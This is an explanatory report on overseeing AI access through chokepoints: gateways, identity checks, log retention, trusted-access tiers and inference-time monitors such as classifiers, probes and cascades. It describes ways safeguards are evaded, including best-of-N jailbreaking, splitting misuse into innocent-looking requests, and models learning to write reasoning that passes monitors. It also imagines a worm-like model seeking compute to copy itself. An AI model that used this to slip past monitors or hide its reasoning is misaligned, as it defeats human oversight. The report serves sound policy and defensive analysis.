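# Chokepoint monitoring of access to AI models: what it can see, how it is bypassed and how long it can last

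## What a chokepoint is and where access to AI passes through one

Chokepoint monitoring oversees artificial intelligence (AI) through the few companies that most of its users depend on. A chokepoint is a point that most access to AI must pass through, where a few organisations can observe that access and stop it. Chokepoints exist because the most capable models need more computing power than ordinary people own, and because the leading developers mostly keep their models on servers and sell access instead of handing out copies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, serves around one billion people this way, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

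Governments and developers hope to use these points to learn who is using AI and for what, and to cut off dangerous use. "Control" of AI here means human oversight in general: people's ability to know what AI systems are doing and to intervene, whether the danger comes from a person using the system or from the system itself. (Some safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for techniques that keep an uncooperative model from doing harm.)

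Two activities need to be monitored, training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, which happens every time someone uses it.

### The path of one request

When a student asks a question in a tutoring app that a small company has built on another developer's model, the app company knows more about the student than anyone further along the chain, because it has the login, the whole conversation and perhaps a payment card. It also decides what the model receives, since apps commonly add their own text to the user's words. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a mathematics tutor built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The app places the student's question below a few sample exchanges. In one of them, the tutor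 declines to name a presidential candidate because it only answers questions about mathematics. A developer that receives the combined text learns something about the app's purpose as well as the student's question, and could notice if the app stopped being a tutor.

The app company may buy its access from an intermediary, a business that passes other people's requests to a model. Some intermediaries are routers, which forward each request to the developer the app has chosen. A router can identify the app company, which is its customer, but it can distinguish the student from the app's other users only if the app supplies a label. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one such label, a string that lets the developer tell end users apart without learning who they are.

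Cloud marketplaces are a different kind of intermediary because they run the model themselves. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models on its own machines, so the student's question may never reach the developer. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that developers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run, and that AWS does not pass them customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS looks for abuse with automated tools, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also rules out access by AWS's own operators, with exceptions for particular models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose whether Bedrock keeps their prompts and outputs, but one setting lets AWS share them with the model's developer, and AWS requires that setting for certain models. A good deal of traffic takes this route.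 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned 20 to 25% of its 2025 inference revenue through cloud companies.

Requests that do go to the developer arrive at its API gateway. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another.) The gateway checks the account, records the request and can refuse it. The developer has the full text, the time, the volume of traffic and the name on the account, but that name belongs to the tutoring company or the intermediary. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that app companies attach a hashed username or email address to each request. Hashing is a one-way scrambling that produces a stable label and hides the original. OpenAI does not require this step. The developer's own model sits behind the gateway, often with an inference-time monitor, which is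 software, usually another model, that examines requests, outputs or internal activity while the model runs.

All of this happens on specialised chips, which the developer often rents from a compute provider, a company that supplies chips for training or running models. When the customer rents raw computing power, storage and networks and installs its own software, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google is an exception among the large developers because its DeepMind laboratory uses chips that its parent company owns. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a compute provider has at least its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but needs access to a customer's code and data to learn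 in more detail what the customer is running. The provider's records show OpenAI or Anthropic as the customer and do not include the student.

So companies further along the path from the user handle more people's traffic but know less about each person. The tutoring company can name the student but sees only its own users, while the compute provider carries the traffic of millions of people and cannot tell them apart. When different companies own the steps, no single company can both identify users and see the wider traffic. A regulator also cannot assume that every company on the path is honest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the developer, the business that deploys the model and the end user as separate possible adversaries, because a deployer can lie about which model it is running just as a user can lie about the purpose of a question.

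### The path of a training run

A training run involves far fewer parties. The developer uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, with no app, intermediary, gateway or outside user. If the developer rents the chips, the compute provider is the one outside company well placed to notice the run. It knows who the customer is, how many chips they are renting, how the chips are connected and how many hours to bill. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert those chip-hours into FLOP (the arithmetic operations used to measure the size of a training run) without looking at any code or data.

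Training is therefore easier to monitor than inference. Ansari notes that training customers are few, large and identifiable, and commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often generated by other programs. The law has also focused on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Ansari finds that neither this threshold nor its American and British counterparts attach any obligation to inference.

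That leaves a growing gap, because developers can now make a model more capable at the inference stage, by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model had to answer in a single pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> with heavy inference. Epoch AI estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, and research and training used the rest.

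### Four things a chokepoint might control

Proposals for monitoring often run together four dangers that arise at different places on these paths.

The most familiar problem is misuse by customers, such as someone asking a model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The request must pass through the app company, the intermediary and the developer, so each has some chance of catching it.

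A competitor can copy a model without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and at the gateway it appears as a long series of requests that may each look ordinary. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries each user may make. Theft of the parameters themselves is a problem of physical and computer security, for which Heim and colleagues hold the developer and the compute provider jointly responsible.

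A group that trains its own dangerous model does not have to use another company's gateway, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see it, however good their monitoring is. Only the group's compute provider is likely to notice. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties of compute providers to technology companies that use their own chips, so that no company could avoid those duties by calling its training internal.

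The remaining danger is harmful action by AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In these cases there may be no malicious customer to find. Egan and Heim imagine a model that, like a computer worm, seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, which would deny such a model an account. This check works only against an agent that tries to buy computing power itself, not against one that its developer runs in-house or that acts through a real customer's account.

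### Structured access and compute governance

The idea of governing AI at these points has two sources, one concerned with models and the other with chips.

Shevlane's term for the first is *structured access*. AI researchers had been debating which results were safe to publish, and Shevlane thought the debate too narrow, because choosing what to publish is a very poor way to control how people use a model. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. People could not use the model at all unless they found a substitute for the missing code, and then they could use it for anything. Publication is also irreversible, and recipients can pass on what they receive.

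In Shevlane's alternative, a developer lets people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model file. The developer can then impose two kinds of restriction. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model, or building another, to escape the use controls. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 was an early example. It approved users and apps, allowed some purposes, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane acknowledged the objection that this concentrates power in the developers, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. That answer is reasonable, but somebody would still have to set up such an arrangement.

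The other source, *compute governance*, starts from the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while advanced chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a handful of companies dominate. It credits Tim Hwang with one of the earliest treatments of the subject, in 2018. Much of the early policy concerned the sale of chips. Egan and Heim turned to renting, arguing that a government cannot call back an exported chip or control its later use, whereas a cloud company can shut off a customer at any time. Heim and colleagues later proposed that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers between AI companies and regulators, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on the state's behalf.

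### Know your customer

Both approaches borrow *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules from banking more often than any other tool. These rules require a business to verify who a customer is and who controls that customer.

In the United States the duty grew over almost half a century. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act. For years regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and few banks complied. Egan and Heim date the change to 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Customers often split a large sum into deposits below the threshold, a practice called *structuring*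 that Congress prohibited in 1986.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress ordered minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*, a rule issued jointly with the banking regulators in 2003, put those standards into effect. Under the rule, a bank must take reasonable steps to verify the person's identity, keep the records, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. Shell companies could still hide their real owners. According to FinCEN's chronology, a further rule came only in 2016. It required banks to identify the *beneficial owners* of companies that open accounts, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them, and gave banks until 2018 to comply.

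BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two ways to apply the duty to check customers to AI. Cloud companies could check the developers who rent their chips, which would mainly address dangerous development, or AI companies could check the people who use their models, which would mainly address misuse.

### Four conditions for a useful chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make chips a good place to intervene: chips are detectable, excludable (one can keep people from having them) and quantifiable, and their supply is concentrated. For access to AI in general, these properties reduce to three conditions: concentration, visibility and the power to act. A chokepoint also requires a fourth condition, a lack of substitutes.

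Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The evidence for concentration among developers is rougher. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a combined 77% of business use in mid-2025, but the figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and may be out of date.

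How much a company needs to see depends on what it is looking for. A provider can notice a very large training run from its invoices, but recognising a request for help with a pathogen requires software or a person to examine the request itself. Customers may resent having their data examined. When AWS began sharing some Bedrock data with developers, the security firm Securosis protested that regulated businesses had chosen Bedrock because it promised that developers would never see their data.

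To have the power to act, a company must be able to cut off the right party, and often it cannot. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity on its restricted GPT-6 Cyber model, it may suspend only the user responsible, provided the app company has labelled its users. Otherwise, it may suspend the entire organisation. A company must also have a reason to use this power, and the early history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that a legal duty without penalties gives companies little incentive.

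The lack of substitutes is the condition most likely to fail. Monitoring can cause *displacement*, the movement of users from monitored access to unmonitored access. Commenters on the 2003 banking rule warned the Treasury Department that, without uniform requirements, customers would take their accounts to whichever institution seemed to check least. Regulators could respond by applying similar rules to every kind of institution. In AI, the substitutes include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, these models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on the index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Uniform rules for the companies that serve models would not cover a copy that someone runs at home.

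## API gateways: identity checks, logs and suspension

The developer's API gateway is the strongest chokepoint for requests sent directly to the developer, because one company can both read the text and close the account. Contracts limit how far developers use these powers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let some customers keep their text out of the usual logs.

### What a gateway does with a request

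The gateway first checks which customer a request comes from. A program usually identifies the customer with an API key, a long secret string that the developer issues to the customer. The key doesn't show who is using it, so developers rely on contracts to restrict who uses the keys. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract with companies, forbid customers to buy, sell or transfer keys or to resell access to an account, and make each customer responsible for what its end users do.

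Such terms do not protect against a stolen key. Anthropic is therefore phasing out keys for customers who use its riskier cybersecurity features. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires customers in the basic tier to replace their keys at least every seven days and bans keys for them from December 15, 2026. Anthropic recommends that the customer's own identity system confirm the identity of each program, which then receives a short-lived credential.

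Next, the gateway checks the account's limits. Developers cap how many requests an account may send and how many tokens (the fragments of words that models process and generate) it may use in a given period. These caps ration computing capacity, but they also slow down anyone who needs many answers, such as a competitor distilling the model.

A request within the limits goes to the model, usually with an automated check for misuse. The gateway also writes records, some of which describe the request without quoting it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) list token counts, triggered safety filters, IP addresses (which identify a connection to the internet) and device identifiers. OpenAI calls such information *system data* and distinguishes it from customer content, which is the prompts and responses. A customer can have OpenAI store its content in a chosen region, such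 as Europe, but OpenAI may still hold the system data elsewhere.

Finally, the developer keeps the content for a limited time or discards it once the model has answered. If it finds a problem, it can refuse further requests or suspend the account.

### What the records reveal

Each record answers a different question about the user, and each leaves something out.

| Record | What it shows | What it does not show |
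|---|---|---|
| Account name and billing details | Who opened the account and who pays | Who is using it, if several people share a login or key |
| IP address and device identifier | Which connection and machine sent the request | Where the end user is, if an app company's server sent it |
| Token counts and times | How heavily and how regularly the account uses the model | What the requests are about |
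| Safety-filter results | Which requests the software found suspicious | Misuse that the software missed |
| Prompts and responses | What the user asked and what the model answered | Why the user asked, and what they did with the answer |

The user's purpose is the hardest of these gaps to close. A security engineer and a thief may ask for the same analysis of a software flaw in the same words, and the thief can lie about the reason. The developer also can't see how an answer is used after it leaves the gateway. If a user runs the model's code on their own computer, the developer learns the result only if the user mentions it later. The developer can learn more when the code runs on its own machines. When Claude runs code for a customer in a container (an isolated computing environment), Anthropic keeps data from the container for up to 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*.

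### How long developers keep the text

AI developers delete most prompts and responses within weeks. OpenAI stores them in abuse-monitoring logs, along with its classifiers' results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the company's retention periods. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out the rules for the Gemini API, and Google applies different rules to customers who use models through its cloud business.

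| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or up to 2 years if classifiers flag them |
| Gemini API | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts that Google investigates after a classifier's warning | Up to 90 days |
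| Google Cloud, a cyber-permissive version of Gemini 4 and the most advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Some features store text for longer because they need it to work. OpenAI's conversation feature, for example, keeps a conversation until the customer deletes it. For ordinary requests, though, what evidence survives depends largely on the first automated check. If the police tell Anthropic in June about a crime planned in March, Anthropic will probably have only the exchanges that its classifiers flagged at the time. It may also have the classifiers' scores for those exchanges, because it keeps scores for up to seven years.

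### Zero data retention and its blind spot

Even 30 days is too long to keep logs for some organisations that handle health records or financial data. Developers offer them zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the developer discards each prompt and response once it has sent the response. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it approves, and makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

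Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic's ZDR doesn't cover uploaded files, batch requests or its consumer apps, and Anthropic may still keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners identify as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing automated systems still examine every interaction under zero data retention (ZDR), but only one at a time. They can block an openly dangerous request but cannot recognise a danger that emerges only across several requests.

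Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A developer that logs prompts could notice the near-identical failures long before the 300th. Without the text, it might still count the account's blocked requests, but it could not compare them. Espionage and extortion campaigns may be even harder to spot, because an attacker can divide the work into steps that each look like routine programming and trigger no warning.

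Privacy rules can reduce what a provider is able to monitor, regardless of how trustworthy the customer is. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first get approval for a special retention arrangement. In Canada, Japan and India, among other places, the only choices are Zero Data Retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps nearly all content out of the abuse logs. European customers also have options that preserve more monitoring.

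Developers have begun to treat this blind spot as unacceptable for their most capable models, but they disagree about the remedy. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required data to be retained for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, including for customers with ZDR and on every cloud platform that offers the models. Its staff cannot read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read it in limited cases, such as after an automated warning, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Google requires its cloud customers to agree to share this data with Anthropic before they can use Mythos 5 or the related but more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. The rule has exceptions, as Anthropic also refers to organisations with a "data retention exemption" for these models.

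OpenAI decided to keep offering ZDR and change the monitoring instead. Its Private Safety Processing system, announced in August 2026, keeps the text on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, but not the text. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more.

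This arrangement suits an honest bank with a criminal among its employees, because the bank will want to investigate. It is weaker when the customer is itself the criminal, because that customer would have no reason to share anything and OpenAI would have to decide whether to suspend it based only on a label. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can take the stronger step of withdrawing ZDR for particular models from a particular customer, then keep flagged text and have people read it. But it promises the customer written notice in advance, which would also warn a guilty customer.

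Google's prompt logging depends on the type of contract a customer has, which is a poor guide to the danger the customer poses. Customers who sign a Master Agreement instead of accepting Google's online terms are exempt by default from prompt logging for most Google models. For the cyber-permissive Gemini model, Google may log these customers' text but has no right to let its employees read it.

### Identity checks

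Logs record what an account does, and providers use identity checks to try to find out who is behind it. OpenAI introduced these checks for API customers in April 2025, after announcing that it would remove the accounts of some users from China and North Korea. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes a new status, Verified Organization, that gave customers access to advanced models. Applicants had to present a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

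OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the current rules, which allow an individual to verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI asks for the physical document, not a scan or a digital licence, and may compare the photograph with a selfie. For some products it also checks the business's legal name and address, perhaps its registration number, and evidence that the applicant may act for it. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts particular models and features without shutting anyone out of OpenAI's services entirely. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese-language article from June 2026, interprets the limit on each ID as a measure against people who register accounts in bulk, sometimes to train other models.

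Anthropic followed a year later, in April 2026, when it began asking some consumers for an ID and a live selfie. A privacy policy that took effect on July 8 formalised the practice, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Most users have had no reason to expect a check at sign-up. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks of the platform. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

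A successful check shows only that someone with a matching face and document was present when the account was verified. A month later, someone else or an automated program could be sending the requests. Verifying an app company also does not identify the people who use its app.

A registered front company with a willing employee could also meet OpenAI's published requirements. Unlike the American banking rules, these do not mention beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, although OpenAI's review may include "compliance or risk screening".

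### Trusted access to riskier capabilities

Identity matters more when it determines what a model will do for the user. In trusted-access programmes, a developer relaxes some safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as OpenAI shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

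Vetting users suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need many of the same things. A defender who wants to confirm that a repair works may need code that exploits the original flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access handled a request for a working demonstration of one published flaw. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refused and offered defensive help, such as a tool to find vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group of defenders of critical infrastructure, would also do so. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. Vetted users therefore mostly got fewer refusals, and anyone who took over a vetted account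 would get the same.

Anthropic has had three access tiers since October 2026. Defense Access is open to individuals and covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this tier.

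The evidence Anthropic requires for the middle tier is harder to fake than a photo ID. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm with neither must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Other safeguards depend on the applicant's word. For example, organisations attest that they carry out background checks and control outgoing network traffic.

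The programme also addresses unknown users behind a known customer. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which clients could write prompts. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules from the same month lists further grounds for caution, including work done mainly for military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

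Both developers make access to riskier capabilities depend on being able to monitor their use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). The current programme requires data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also restricts the programme on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Botcrawl, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI may similarly limit its permissive cyber models under ZDR and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

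In biology, developers worry about malicious employees at legitimate institutions as well as impostors. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, whose research purpose must fit their institutional mission. Its terms refer to controls against misuse by insiders, including periodic reviews of who has access and a named person to oversee it. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It makes sense for a laboratory to watch for misuse by its own staff, because it knows them far better than OpenAI does. But OpenAI may respond to a report by suspending access without a refund, which gives the laboratory a reason not to report.

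Applicants who want OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, go through a separate process. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build pandemic preparedness tools.

### Suspension and counts of banned accounts

Developers usually take other steps before suspending a customer. Google may begin by emailing the customer to ask about its use of the Gemini API. It can then limit the customer's usage, suspend access temporarily and, for serious violations, close the account permanently, which may also end the customer's access to other Google services. When Google contacts a customer about a suspension or closure, it includes a link for appeals. OpenAI's older terms allow it to suspend a customer or a single end user to prevent a credible risk of harm, or for repeated or material violations. They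 also commit OpenAI to reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to fix the problem.

The number of accounts a developer has banned is a poor measure of misuse, because it may rise when more people misbehave or when the developer gets better at catching them. It also doesn't show how many people were misusing the model, since one person may have opened fifty accounts and an app company's single account may serve thousands of people, most of them innocent. The count leaves out misuse that the classifiers missed, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the developer cannot go back and search for it with a better classifier.

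A ban also does not show what the user did next. They may have given up, borrowed a colleague's login or moved to an open-weight model, and the developer's records would look much the same in each case. Ban counts are hard to compare across companies, because a customer who stops after a warning email from Google is never counted as banned.

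## Inference-time monitors: detecting harmful use as a model runs

A developer that handles millions of requests a day cannot have people read them all, so it relies on software to pick out the few that may be dangerous. These inference-time monitors determine which requests the developer refuses, which text it keeps for longer and which accounts its staff investigate. Some now need little enough computing power to run on all of a model's traffic. They are much weaker at distinguishing a security engineer from a thief, or at recognising a crime that a user has split into ordinary-looking requests.

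### What monitors examine

The most familiar monitor is a text classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The developer blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more text from innocent users.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two monitors that Anthropic built to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier rescores the answer with every new token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then wrote examples of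 both kinds. The researchers varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. To cover a new danger, the developer can revise the list and generate new examples.

Some answers look harmful only when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with a single *exchange classifier* that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

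A probe doesn't read text at all. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in them. The simplest version computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed h, the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model for which it was trained, and whoever runs it needs access to that model's activations. An app company or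 router that forwards requests to someone else's model can use a text classifier but not a probe.

Monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews earlier work and reports that this can reveal misconduct that is harder to detect from the model's actions and answers. Training a model against the monitor can make this method less reliable, because the model may learn to write reasoning that passes. Newer models also show signs of having more control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the models the company has tested that are best at controlling the contents of their reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

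These monitors usually judge a single request or conversation. Account-level analysis combines many requests and conversations to look for repeated alerts, near-identical prompts or steps that form a plan. It depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. There is little public evidence on how well it works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) see their work at Google DeepMind as a supplement to user-level methods, but they tested only the detection of harmful prompts.

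### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct.

Now suppose a second monitor checks only those alerts, and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

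| Requests | Harmful | Innocent | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second monitor | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If a person needs five minutes per alert, reviewing all of the first monitor's alerts would take about 840 hours. Reviewing only those left after the second monitor filters them would take less than 16 hours, but the developer would miss about nine more harmful requests.

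The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If the same technical vocabulary confuses both, the second might also flag half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%. About 5,000 innocent requests would then remain, and fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real. Combining different kinds of monitor may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores were less closely correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. A probe and a text classifier could still make the same mistakes on innocent traffic, which this comparison did not cover.

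The figure of 100 harmful requests matters just as much. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, about half of the first monitor's alerts would be real, even with no change to the monitor. Developers can't measure the true number directly because their counts leave out the misuse their monitors miss.

### How a cascade saves money

A developer can arrange its monitors in a *cascade*, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. The first monitor can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to another check, not a refusal.

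Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers, the smaller costing about a third as much to run as the larger. The small one screened everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per request, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The small classifier accounts for over three quarters of that compute. The researchers then replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, for an average of about 0.055 units. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving they report. For the requests the probe passes on, the system takes a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's score (0.45).

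Google's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It clears requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends the rest to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way, the combination made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has used the researchers' findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

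Anthropic protects Fable 5.1 against cyber misuse with a similar design. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained classifier then helps determine whether to block the conversations that the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, so a false alarm often means a weaker answer instead of none. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

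Human reviewers usually see an exchange too late to stop the answer. A model starts replying within a second or so, before a reviewer could read the conversation. Software therefore decides whether to stop the answer, and reviewers examine flagged exchanges afterwards to decide what should happen to the account.

### What the published tests found

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported Anthropic's first public test. The company invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would make the model answer most questions in a forbidden field, and offered up to $15,000. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let participants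 receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

That prototype also refused many innocent requests, so the researchers trained new classifiers that were more practical to deploy. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic on Claude.ai, or 38,000 of every 10 million requests, and needed 23.7% more computing power to run.

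Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, which suggested a way to monitor with less computation. The 2026 system grew out of this idea, and its developers compared it with three alternatives. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

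| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (the older pair) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

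The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the older pair still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add less than 1%. The evidence on security is weaker because serious jailbreaks were rare. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, and only one was found, which could be partly luck. The bounty and the questions also changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

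Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their updated version of the older pair already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

All these catch rates come from attacks that researchers or paid testers devised. The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody knows how much misuse that traffic contained or how much the system missed.

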